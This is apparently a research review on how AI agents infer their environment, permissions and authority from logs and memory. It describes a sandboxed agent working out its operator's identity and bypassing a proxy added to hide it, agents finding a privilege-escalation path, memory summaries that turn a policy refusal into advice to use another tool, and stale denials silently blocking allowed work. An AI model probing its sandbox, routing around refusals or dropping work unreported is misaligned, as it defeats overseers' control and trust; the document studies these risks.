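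The agent can now predict that a job of 400 calls will take at least 30 seconds, and that a steady ten calls a second should never be refused. It can also check the estimate, which implies 190 accepted calls in 9 seconds.

The calculation depends on conditions that a log may not show. The bucket must have been full, which takes up to 10 seconds without calls after the previous spell. The agent must have used up its tokens each time, or the counts are only lower bounds. If another client was steadily drawing two tokens a second from the same bucket, the agent would estimate a refill rate of 8 and see no sign of the other client. Records from ordinary work are the right source for this estimate, since sending bursts just to find the limit creates the load that the limit is meant to prevent.

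### Joining names into a layout graph

Layout records combine through shared names. The agent can treat each machine, service, file or account as a point in a graph, and each record that connects two of them as a link:

| Record | Link | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A failed backup check reports that backup-02 could not reach reports.example.com | backup-02 connects to the reports service | The setting may be out of date |
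| A certificate covers reports.example.com and payroll.example.com | The same people run both services | The services may share nothing else |
| A log on the reports service shows a login by svc-backup | The account svc-backup can use the reports service | The login may have been a one-off |
| A job list names svc-backup as the owner of a job on backup-02 | svc-backup runs work on backup-02 | The job may be disabled |

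No record mentions both backup-02 and payroll, but the graph connects them through the reports service, so an agent might infer that backup-02 holds copies of payroll data. The agent could easily overrate this inference, which depends on three steps: backup-02 copies data from the reports service, the shared certificate means shared management, and services under the same management share their backups. If each step is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the conclusion is right with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51.

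A single record can add many connections. If the agent knows of one group of five linked machines and another of eight, one name that appears in both connects 40 pairs of machines that had no path between them before.

The name must refer to the same thing in both places, though. On every machine, "localhost" means that machine, and the path /data can mean a different folder in every container. If an agent merges two different machines or folders because they share a name, each gets all of the other's links, which does more damage than one wrong link. An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a machine's name and its numerical address as two machines. An agent that stores the source of each link can at least undo a bad merge later.

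The permission map also depends on the accounts in the graph, because each success or denial applies only to the account under which the call ran. If the agent's file tool uses one account and its database tool another, pooling their results rules out policies for one account based on evidence about the other.

### Mining access rules from logs

Administrators have a similar problem when they inherit a system whose rules nobody wrote down. They can use policy mining to try to recover the rules from a log of who did what. Much of the research on policy mining concerns attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to properties of users and resources instead of naming each one.

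Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, presented what they believed to be the first algorithm for mining such policies from logs. They note that a log gives only a lower bound on permissions because it omits those that people hold but have not used, so the algorithm must grant some permissions that are missing from the log. It scores each candidate policy on its size, the unlogged permissions it adds and the logged ones it leaves out, and looks for the best balance.

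One of their examples has only three log entries: a lecturer adds a score to a course's gradebook, the same lecturer reads a score, and a teaching assistant adds one. Both people teach the course, so the algorithm infers that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. This is the actual rule in the example, but it also lets the assistant read scores, which the assistant never did in the log. The same three entries could have come from a university where assistants may enter scores but not read them.

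With logs that contained 60 per cent of the real permissions, the mined policies had an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means identical. A policy that granted only what was in the log would have scored 0.6. On average, less than 3 per cent of the permissions in the mined policies were in neither the log nor the original policy. But Xu and Stoller generated these logs from tidy sets of rules, and they regard logs that are at least 90 per cent complete as typical in practice. An agent that has used only a small part of a large system has a much less complete record.

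D'Antoni and colleagues tested their tool on three months of real logs from 11 roles in four AWS accounts. The tool narrows an existing policy to fit the requests that the role made. On average it removed about 76 per cent of the permitted actions, and in one role it cut them from 235 to 2. When the tool used only the first half of the log, the narrowed policies allowed every request in the whole log. When it used only the first tenth, one policy allowed just 62 per cent. The early entries were unrepresentative because they included setup work, such as creating resources that the role later deleted. The tool results an agent collects in its first weeks are unrepresentative in the same way.

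The tool at first generalised badly from the actions a role had not used. For each of six roles, D’Antoni and colleagues gave a version of it a list of unused actions and asked for a rule to deny them. Every rule it produced denied everything. Names such as lambda:DeleteFunction and logs:CreateGroup share no beginning or ending, so only a wildcard covered both. The tool could not produce a useful rule until it had a way to list names separately. An agent that condenses denials from two unrelated services into "this account has no access" overgeneralises in the same way.

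Language models can do this kind of inference, though not reliably on large inputs in the published tests. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) gave models complete tables of allowed and forbidden accesses and asked for the underlying rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on small tables, but the results became erratic on larger ones. At 4,000 cells, with the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly granted permissions, while the normally stronger Pro scored 0.36. Only 23 per cent of the accesses that Pro's rules allowed were allowed in the table. Pro's accuracy was 67 per cent, whereas a rule that refused everything would have scored about 90 per cent, because about nine cells in ten were denials.

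Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, found that a model reading raw logs performed worse beyond about 500 entries. They then had the model write a program that read the log and passed it to a conventional mining algorithm. On synthetic logs from a rule-based system, this recovered all the permissions once the log had 600 to 800 entries. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind today's best, so the size limits are probably higher now. The workaround seems more important than the limits, because an agent that can run code doesn't need to hold the whole log in its context.

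Better algorithms do not solve the problem of exceptions. When Kumar and colleagues mined logs from a system in which owners grant access file by file, coverage levelled off at 80 to 89 per cent. The rest were individual grants that followed no pattern. Rhapsody, an algorithm from Cotrini's doctoral thesis, is guaranteed to find exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct, but that guarantee does not extend to one-off exceptions, which follow no rule.

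### Planning only with actions known to work

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) asked what a planning agent can do with past records if it may never fail. They had in mind cases such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a body, where a failed step has serious consequences and the robot cannot make a new plan. The agent has no description of its actions and may not experiment, so it must rely on records of plans that succeeded.

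Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, the facts it makes true. A record shows the state before the action and the state after it. If a fact was absent on some occasion when the action worked, the action does not require it. The true preconditions of an action a must therefore be among the facts present every time:

pre(a) ⊆ s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the states before each recorded success. The program then assumes the worst and treats every fact in that intersection as required.

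Suppose the maintenance agent has run its archive script three times, always at night, with the backup disk mounted and no other job running. Under this method, it treats all three conditions as necessary. If someone later has it run the script during the day and the script works, the agent drops the nighttime condition and keeps the other two. It will never try the script with the disk unmounted, even if the script doesn't use that disk.

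The method guarantees that every plan it produces will work. The learned preconditions are at least as strict as the real ones, so any action they allow is possible and has the predicted result. But the program will sometimes find no plan when one exists, and with no records it can do nothing.

Stern and Juba calculated how many recorded plans are enough to keep that cost low. With |A| actions and |X| variables that each take at most d values, it is enough to have

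m ≥ (2 ln d) |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

recorded plans. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program will then solve all but a fraction ε of new solvable tasks, provided that they come from the same mix as the old ones. For 12 actions, 20 yes-or-no variables and 5 per cent for both ε and δ, the formula gives about 9,600 plans, or 26 years of nightly runs. This is a worst-case figure and fewer will often do, but it shows how expensive it can be to learn each action separately without taking any risk.

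Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, reduced the number of recorded plans needed by generalising across objects. Their program learns about moving a truck between any two places, whereas the earlier program learned separately about moving from A to B and from B to C. For a small delivery problem with the same 5 per cent levels, 324 recorded plans are enough, however many trucks and places there are. In tests on 12 standard planning problems, the program recovered the true model from at most two recorded plans. Juba and colleagues also proved that no other model that can be shown to be safe from the same records permits more plans. They distinguish safe models from those that are merely consistent with the records, many of which allow actions that would fail.

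This kind of generalising can break the guarantee when applied to permissions. Juba and colleagues assume that the program can observe every relevant fact. Suppose the agent's description of a folder includes its name and its disk but not who may open it. After successful reads of several folders, the program would conclude that reading works on any folder on a mounted disk, including payroll-archive. The older method would not attempt "read payroll-archive", because it would have no record of that action succeeding. If the description included the permission, the newer method would also be safe, because the permission would have been present at every successful read and would stay on the list of preconditions.

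Aineto and Scala's version of the method uses failed actions as well as successful ones. A failure shows that at least one required fact was missing, but if several were missing, it does not show which. If the archive script fails while the disk is unmounted and another job is running, either could be the cause. If the unmounted disk was the only difference from earlier successes, the agent knows that the script needs the disk to be mounted. Failures show nothing about an action's effects, and they do not enlarge the set of actions that the agent can safely take. They do rule out plans that a more optimistic agent would still consider.

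The early versions of the theory also assume that an action always has the same effects, but the effects of many commands depend on the situation. Saving a file, for example, may create a new one or overwrite an old one. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the safety guarantee to such actions (PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems). In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) relax the requirement to see everything and work out when a program can still recover an equivalent model from partial information about actions and states. This is closer to the situation of an agent whose log contains commands and their output but no full description of the system.

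### Executable is not authorised

In this literature, a "safe" plan is one that will not fail. Deleting the backups is safe in this sense if the agent has deleted them successfully before and the same conditions hold again. An action that exceeded the agent's authority therefore counts as safe to repeat under those conditions if the system allowed it the first time.

Policy miners face the same problem. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests. Xu and Stoller allow for entries that record the use of wrongly granted permissions. Their method flags rules with little support in the log as suspect, and analysts then have to decide whether each one is a mistake. Frequency is a weak clue for an agent, because a legitimate action such as restoring a server from backup may happen only once a year, while a badly written nightly job can use access it shouldn't have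 every night.

Conservative learning can respect authorisation if the records include it. Suppose an administrator's approval was on file at the time of every successful deletion, and the log records this. The program will then treat approval as a precondition for deletion, whether or not the system checks for it. If the log omits approvals, the program cannot learn that they mattered. How well the guarantee keeps the program within its limits therefore depends on which facts developers choose to record. The same is true of systems that learn policies to restrict agents.

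### What the records cannot settle

An agent's records cover only what its past tasks touched. For the AWS role that went from 235 permitted actions to 2, a map based on successes would have missed nearly everything the account could do. Agents also tend to stop gathering evidence about a resource after being denied access. An agent that reads backup-reports every night keeps confirming that it has access, but if it sensibly leaves payroll-archive alone, it won't notice that its map is outdated when an administrator grants access.

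More coverage would complete the map of the enforced boundary but leave the intended boundary unknown. In the folder example, the system might enforce any of 1,024 policies, and people might want any of 1,024 policies whichever one it enforces. An agent that worked out the enforced policy exactly would have 10 of the 20 bits needed to identify both. The system applies its rules regardless of what anyone wants, so once the agent knows those rules, further outcomes are equally likely under every intended policy. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so more successful reads add no evidence about what people want.

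Administrators set permissions to reflect what they want, so the enforced policy is evidence of the intended one. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully they maintain the settings, which the outcomes don't show.

Kumar and colleagues describe this gap in ordinary organisations, where permissions change over years until the logs no longer match what managers think the policy is. Their system translates the rules it mines into plain language so that managers can check the rules against their goals and correct them.

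## What memory systems keep, lose and let go stale

An agent can reason well about its permissions only if its records still show what the system refused, under which account and why. Few records keep these details, because hosts shorten old text to save space and agents condense their own notes. A denial may be rewritten several times before the agent next uses it.

### From a rule to a technical tip

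Suppose the maintenance agent tries to move a customer file to a test server called test-03, and the host refuses. Over a few weeks, the record of that refusal could change like this:

| Stage | What the memory contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | "12 May, 02:40, account svc-maint, move customers.csv to test-03. Refused by policy: customer data may not go here." | Nothing |
| Summarising | "Couldn't move customers.csv to test-03, refused." | The reason, the date and the account |
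| Merging with a note about a timeout on the same server | "The move tool fails on test-03." | The kind of file, and the fact that there was a refusal |
| Retrieval | The same sentence, returned for any task that involves moving files to test-03 | The other notes from that night |
| Reuse | "The move tool fails here, use another." | Any reason to stop or ask |

The policy restricts where customer data may go, whichever tool moves it, so the final note advises the agent to break the policy. Nobody tampered with the memory, and a busy person might make each of these rewrites. The merge did the most damage because it combined a denial with a timeout and kept only what they had in common. Trying another tool is a sensible response to a timeout, but not to this denial.

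The first record of a tool result is usually complete, because most hosts pass on the whole result. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a separate worker agent instead handles each tool call and returns only values that fit a preset format. This keeps irrelevant or malicious text away from the main agent. But if the format had a field for "failed" and none for the reason, the main agent would not learn of a policy that blocked the call.

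### What summaries leave out

When a session outgrows the model's context, the host usually asks the model for a summary and discards the rest. Developers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures what it loses in long programming tasks. In one benchmark, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but must not copy, under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the prompt told the model to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out once is unlikely to return. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

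Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions with 269 user instructions. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions. They lost 6 per cent of those about what to build, but 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets which files it has moved can list the folder again, but the listing won't show why the host refused to move one. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue, and that a prohibition is needed only to continue correctly. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which mostly covered open models with smaller contexts, found heavier losses, with about 17 per cent of such side constraints surviving.

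The loss matters most when the agent can break the missing rule. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through simulated office and server tasks that always had a permitted solution. When the system also offered a forbidden action, 9 per cent of runs ended in a violation if the agent could still see the limits on its authority, and 55 per cent did if its summary omitted them. In a further comparison on four tasks, no runs ended in a violation when the summary kept the limits, and 87 per cent did when it omitted them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures show how much harm an omission can do but not how often one happens.

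In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), models wrote the summaries themselves. Across seven models, compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 30 per cent. In a closer check of 81 runs, the rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 40 per cent when it didn't. Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as a ban on wiping a production database. The rule about test-03 belongs to the more vulnerable group, because a model's training doesn't cover which of a company's servers may hold customer data.

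Chen also found that which model wrote the summary mattered more than which agent used it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Violations did not increase if the rule first appeared in the system message, which hosts normally preserve, but they rose by 33 percentage points if it first appeared in a tool output, as denials do.

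Lost rules don't explain every violation, though. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

### Errors in merging and updating

Many long-lived agents also keep notes that they update as new material arrives. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests whether such updates preserve permissions. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages in batches and maintains the notes. A second model then acts on the notes without seeing the messages. In one case, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, and later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the supplier under the category of lunches and reception refreshments. The writer copies that category into the permission in the notes, so an order for refreshments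 looks authorised.

The executor carried out 0.8 per cent of unauthorised requests when the writer saw the whole history at once and produced structured notes, and 27.7 per cent when the writer updated its notes batch by batch. The errors came from the notes, since the executor acted on false permissions in 99 per cent of trials but in only 1 of 390 after the researchers corrected the notes. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three batches reduced the average rate to 4.3 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the raw log even if the agent normally reads something shorter.

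An agent's own log can cause the same kind of error. Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history for each of the executor's decisions, and the writer created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, against 4 in a comparison that used neutral text. Nearly all the failures introduced this way occurred because the writer read an order, an escalation or even a refusal as a grant of permission. After three rounds, the executor carried out 14.3 points fewer of the legitimate requests than in the comparison, while unauthorised actions rose by less than 3 points.

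Merging can also remove the source of a statement. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls a note "washed" if it keeps a claim but drops the conditions attached to its source. Under the benchmark's policy, a user's direct statement can authorise an action, but a tool's output alone cannot. A washed note such as "customer exports go to test-03" could have come from the manager in charge of the data or from an old settings file.

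### When a search returns the old rule

Some memory systems mark an outdated note as invalid instead of deleting it, so people can audit it later. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and mem0 did so when the researchers switched off its filter for expired notes. Both ranked it above the replacement in every scenario. According to the researchers, this happened because the revoked policies tended to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours.

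Agents that received both the old and new policies took the unsafe action in 43.1 per cent of trials. An instruction to disregard superseded facts only reduced this to 37.2 per cent, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was superseded. A filter that removed revoked notes before the agent read them reduced it to zero, but it works only if the notes are marked as revoked. When Shen and colleagues described the change only in ordinary prose, three of the systems never recorded a revocation, and the best system recorded it in six of nine scenarios.

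An agent may not act on the right note even when its memory system returns it. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the correct, latest value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them.

### What each kind of record preserves

The form of a record affects which details survive. Typical cases look like this:

| Record | Reason for the denial | Date | Identity used | Task |
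|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Kept if the tool returned it | Kept | Kept if the host logs the account | Usually clear from nearby entries |
| Self-written note | Kept if it seemed useful at the time | Often missing | Usually missing | Often missing |
| Project instruction file | Often kept, because a person wrote down the rule | In the file's change history, if there is one | Often missing, since the rule applies to everyone | General instead of tied to one occasion |
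| Stored procedure | Usually missing | Usually missing | Hidden in whatever login the steps use | The goal survives, the circumstances don't |

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two of these forms. People write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes, called auto memory. Each session starts with the instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, so a reason recorded further down may not be loaded. Anthropic suggests using the notes for build commands, debugging insights and preferences. A note such as "The move tool fails on test-03" fits that description better than the policy does. Anthropic describes both forms as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells developers to use a hook, a program that runs before a tool call, to block an action.

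GitHub's Copilot Memory stores facts about a software project with citations to the code that supports them. GitHub says Copilot checks these citations against the current version of the code before using a fact. This works well for system layout, because a file path or a server name in a settings file is easy to look up again. It is harder to apply to permission denials, which often have no line of code to cite.

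Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* recommends that developers verify stable, useful notes, move them into project documents that the team reviews, and then update or remove the originals so that the copies don't conflict. A reviewer who knows the policy could recognize "use another tool" as bad advice, which no automatic check of the code would reveal.

### Boundary-Aware Skill Memory

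Stored procedures are especially prone to losing limits, because agents usually derive them from successful runs. In August 2026, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, tested what happens when a new task resembles a past success but needs a different tool. They compared the scores that a model gives to possible first words of its next action:

wrong-tool margin = highest score for a wrong tool − highest score for the right tool or for making no call

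The margin in favour of the wrong tool was 7.31 without memory and 10.71 with two retrieved procedures. The scores are logarithmic, so the increase of 3.4 multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong tool by about 30. Lin and colleagues call this effect the Skill Imitation Trap.

Their remedy, Boundary-Aware Skill Memory, stores seven fields for each procedure. The goal, the steps and the tools come from successful runs. The other four fields cover when the procedure applies, signs of risk, actions to avoid and ways to recover from a failure. These four also draw on failed runs where the log includes any. The system shows them to the agent when they are relevant to the situation. A checker then compares the proposed tool call with them and can block or revise it. In multi-step tasks, a repair module also gives the agent a hint after a failure.

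With the boundary fields, the margin fell to 2.26. Extra text of the same length without boundary information also lowered it, to between 5.14 and 6.60, so the content of the fields accounts for only part of the improvement. Preventing the model from attending to the fields raised the margin by 3.45, which is good evidence that their content matters. An average margin of 2.26 still favours the wrong tool by odds of nearly 10 to 1.

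Lin and colleagues ran three benchmarks on Qwen models with extended reasoning switched off. BFCL tests function calls over several turns, including cases where a necessary function is missing. AppWorld has multi-step tasks in simulated apps, and AgentDojo measures both useful work and resistance to malicious instructions planted in tool results. The figures are percentages, and higher is better except for attacks:

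| Test and model | No memory | Procedures only | Procedures and conditions | All boundary fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 8B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| BFCL, 14B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| BFCL, 32B | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| BFCL, 397B | 52.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| AppWorld, 8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| AppWorld, 14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| AppWorld, 32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
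| AppWorld, 397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| AgentDojo, useful work, 8B | 41.0 | 31.5 | 31.6 | 35.9 |
| AgentDojo, useful work, 14B | 29.9 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 33.5 |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks, 8B | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks, 14B | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The paper's headline result is that memory raised the 14B model's AppWorld score by 23.8 points over the same model without memory. The gain over procedures alone was 10.7 points. On BFCL, the boundary fields added less than half a point over procedures alone for the two largest models. The 8B model did less useful work on AgentDojo with any kind of memory than with none. The clearest safety benefit is that the full set of fields made both models less vulnerable to planted instructions than they were without memory, whereas procedures alone made them more vulnerable. The avoidance rules contributed to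 this. When Lin and colleagues removed them from the 8B model's memory, successful attacks rose from 5.9 to 7.0 per cent and useful work fell from 35.9 to 30.9 per cent.

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent remembers an organisation's access rules, though the format would suit such rules. The field for actions to avoid could hold "Customer data may not go to test servers", and the field for conditions could hold a manager's approval, provided that the log the system builds its procedures from still includes both.

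### How quickly permissions go stale

Even a perfectly preserved record becomes misleading if an administrator changes the settings. If a permission has a probability p of changing each day, independently of other days, then

P(no change in n days) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a permission has a 2 per cent chance of changing each day, the chance that it does not change in 30 days is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. For 90 days, it is about 16 per cent. Some permissions will change and then change back, so an old entry can be correct again. If every change switches between allowed and denied, a month-old entry has about a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

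A whole map becomes outdated sooner than any one entry. If each permission has a 2 per cent chance of changing on a given day, and an agent remembers 20 of them, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will change that day. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, and real changes probably cluster around events such as staff moves and security reviews.

GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) states that memories expire after 28 days. A permission that changes at the rate above would have a 43 per cent chance of changing at least once in that time. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the agent would have to recheck the permission within five days. Copilot's facts are safer than this suggests because Copilot checks them before each use. GitHub (2026) explains that information can be hard to find but easy to verify. Permissions are harder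 to verify, because an agent that attempts a deletion to see whether it is still allowed may delete something.

An outdated denial can block allowed work indefinitely if the agent skips the task without mentioning it, because nobody then notices the wrongful refusal.

An agent that infers permission from an old success can overestimate its current authority. An approval to delete backups on one night ends the next morning, but the account may keep the technical right to delete them for years, and every further success would seem to confirm the agent's authority. *Always-On Agents* found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them dynamically, letting them expire or auditing whether the authority was current.

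The wording of a request can reinforce an agent's reliance on outdated memories. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which a remembered fact was no longer valid. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in the user's question. The request "Delete the backups as usual" contains an assumption of this kind, that the usual procedure still applies.

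Measures that reduce unauthorised actions can also block legitimate requests. Cerruti and colleagues tried keeping a permission only if every source cited for it had the power to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but the share of legitimate requests that the executor carried out also fell, from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent.

### Shared memory and changed identities

A permission belongs to a particular account. If agents with different accounts share a memory that leaves out the account, a difference in their permissions can look like a change over time. Suppose the maintenance agent notes on Monday that it can't read payroll-archive, and a payroll agent reads the folder on Tuesday. A memory system that keeps the newer of two conflicting notes would show the folder as open. The maintenance agent tries to read it on Wednesday, and the host denies access. On Thursday,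 the payroll agent finds a note that the folder is closed and stops doing its job, although nobody has changed any settings.

A single agent can create the same confusion by returning under another identity. If an administrator lends the maintenance agent a more powerful account during an emergency, its successes are weak evidence of what its usual account can do. The host will refuse some of the same actions once the agent returns to its usual account, and the agent may mistake those denials for faults because its notes record that the actions worked. A stored procedure could cause more trouble than a note if its steps include logging in with the emergency account, because the agent would log in to that account again when it followed the procedure.

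Recording the account solves only part of the problem, because one agent may use the same account on behalf of different people. *Shared Agent Memory Is a Permissions Problem*, an article from Permit.io, proposes checking at every read and write that the person's rights, the project's policy and the agent's current task all allow access to the memory. Permit.io sells software for such checks, but the proposal is sound, because a person who loses access to a project should also immediately lose access to its contents in an agent's notes.

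GitHub (2026) says that Copilot shows personal preferences only to the user but shares facts about a project with all its contributors. It adds that only actions by users with write access can lead to new shared facts. This division suits coding conventions that hold for everyone on the project, but it suits permissions less well because two contributors may have different rights on the project's servers.

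*AIM* (2026) enforces access rules in the search index itself, so one user's search cannot return another's private memories. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories on 91 long episodes involving several people, and found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access rules and honouring deletion requests.

Merging notes makes access control even harder. If the memory system combines a note from the payroll agent with one from the maintenance agent, the result may contain server names or file paths that only one of them was allowed to see. The system must then either withhold the whole note from the other agent or use the original records, if it kept them, to separate the information.

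## What agents have been shown to work out about their surroundings

The maintenance agent is a made-up example, but real agents have inferred a good deal about the systems they run on. Some of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI ran two experiments on its own computers, one with an agent confined to a sandbox and one with agents that had an ordinary researcher's access.

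### OpenClaw in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment in which the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox. At first the sandbox blocked all outside network access, apart from internal proxies that passed the agent's requests to language models. AISI then told the agent to use its tools to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there.

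The first two columns of this table give AISI's findings. The third suggests how an agent could come across the same clue during ordinary work:

| What the agent worked out | The clue | A chance to see it in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's name | Domain names in network settings and certificates | A failed secure connection, whose error message may include certificate details |
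| The full name of the employee running it | A username in the settings the container uses to look up network addresses | Finding out why a lookup failed |
| The cloud provider and the specific hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings | Installing software that depends on the type of machine |
| How the platform routes and authenticates requests to models | The agent's own configuration files | Repairing its own set-up |
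| An accurate chronology of AISI's research themes | More than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, returned by a single call | Asking which models are available |

Some inferences took more reasoning than others. A domain name containing "aisi" nearly identifies the institute, while working out the research timeline required combining many small clues. Researchers often name a fine-tuned model after the purpose of its extra training, so each name reveals an experiment, and a thousand names can reveal what an institute worked on and in what order.

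Nearly everything in the table is about system layout. The agent learned whose machines it was on and how some of them connected. It also learned how the proxy authenticated requests, which is the closest finding to permissions. AISI does not report whether the agent worked out what its account was allowed to do.

After each round of prompting, AISI tried to harden the sandbox, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. For example, AISI added a proxy layer so that the agent would see dummy keys and addresses instead of the institute's own. The agent bypassed the proxy and again found the institute's name in certificates.

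This is hard to prevent because a fact such as who owns a system leaves traces in many places, and the agent needs only one. If there are six independent traces and the hardening removes each with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. Removing everything might not work either, since AISI points out that an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

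The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on the nature of its deployment and what it already knew about AISI's work. This fits DeChant's point that models have plenty of general knowledge but little knowledge of their own circumstances. Once the agent knew the institute's name, it could use its general knowledge of AISI to guess why AISI was running it.

AISI's post describes one agent on one platform and gives no count of wrong guesses or failed runs. It shows that an agent can make these inferences, such as working out the operator's name, but not how often they are right.

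### A staging copy of a cloud platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's second experiment, which was about permissions. Staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a separate staging copy of the institute's research platform, which had no real data and the same defences as the original. They assumed an attacker who already had a researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine and wanted to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or obtain credentials.

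In the first of three methods, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to the staging platform and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the third, a security researcher directed a model interactively and approved each action before it ran.

The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and also the most noise. An engineer who knew the code found many of the problems less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs, and for others the code already had a safeguard elsewhere that the model had not checked. Code review was the easiest method to start, but it became the most laborious because sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time.

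Both of the other methods found a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. Exploiting it took five independent steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data, without the victims doing anything. One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of them. AISI's engineers could follow the attack but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the misconfiguration.

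The enforced boundary allowed something that nobody wanted. The engineers had misunderstood this part of the boundary, and the agent corrected their understanding.

Working on the live platform probably helped because each tool result could confirm one step before the agent planned the next. An agent that only reads code has to get every step right in advance. If it has an 80% chance of judging each of five steps correctly, independently of the others, it gets all five right only about a third of the time. An agent working in a running system can find out that, say, the second step has failed and look for another.

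An agent that learns about its surroundings by trying things out can also trigger security alerts. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on its machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. An agent that drew the same conclusions from results it already had would make no such attempts, so this kind of monitoring would have nothing to detect until the agent acted.

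Other tests suggest that agents can survey a system easily. Sophos, a security company, let OpenClaw explore an internal network, including Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers. Surveying Active Directory took three hours instead of three days, and the whole assessment produced 23 findings. The agent stayed within its configured boundaries throughout, so an agent can map a system thoroughly without overreaching. However, Sophos was reporting on its own trial, and experts had written the boundaries into the agent's instructions.

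*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested six agents of this type on 205 cases in 13 categories of attack. Reconnaissance and discovery were the most common weakness. One likely reason is that a request to list the machines on a network looks much like routine administration, so a model has less cause to refuse it than a request to steal a password.

### Eleven challenges for a deployed agent

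AISI's experiments show what agents found on particular systems, but they don't give a score for comparing models. Google DeepMind has a standard set of tests for making that comparison. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues) divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and their deployment, applying those facts to the model's current situation, and seeking new information about that situation. The paper's eleven challenges test the last two.

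In each challenge, the agent runs on a simulated user's Linux computer and can edit various files, including its own source code and configuration. Typically, a constraint prevents it from reaching its goal, and the prompt doesn't explain the set-up or the constraint. In one challenge, the configuration limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, but the task needs a longer answer. To succeed, the agent must notice the limit and change it.

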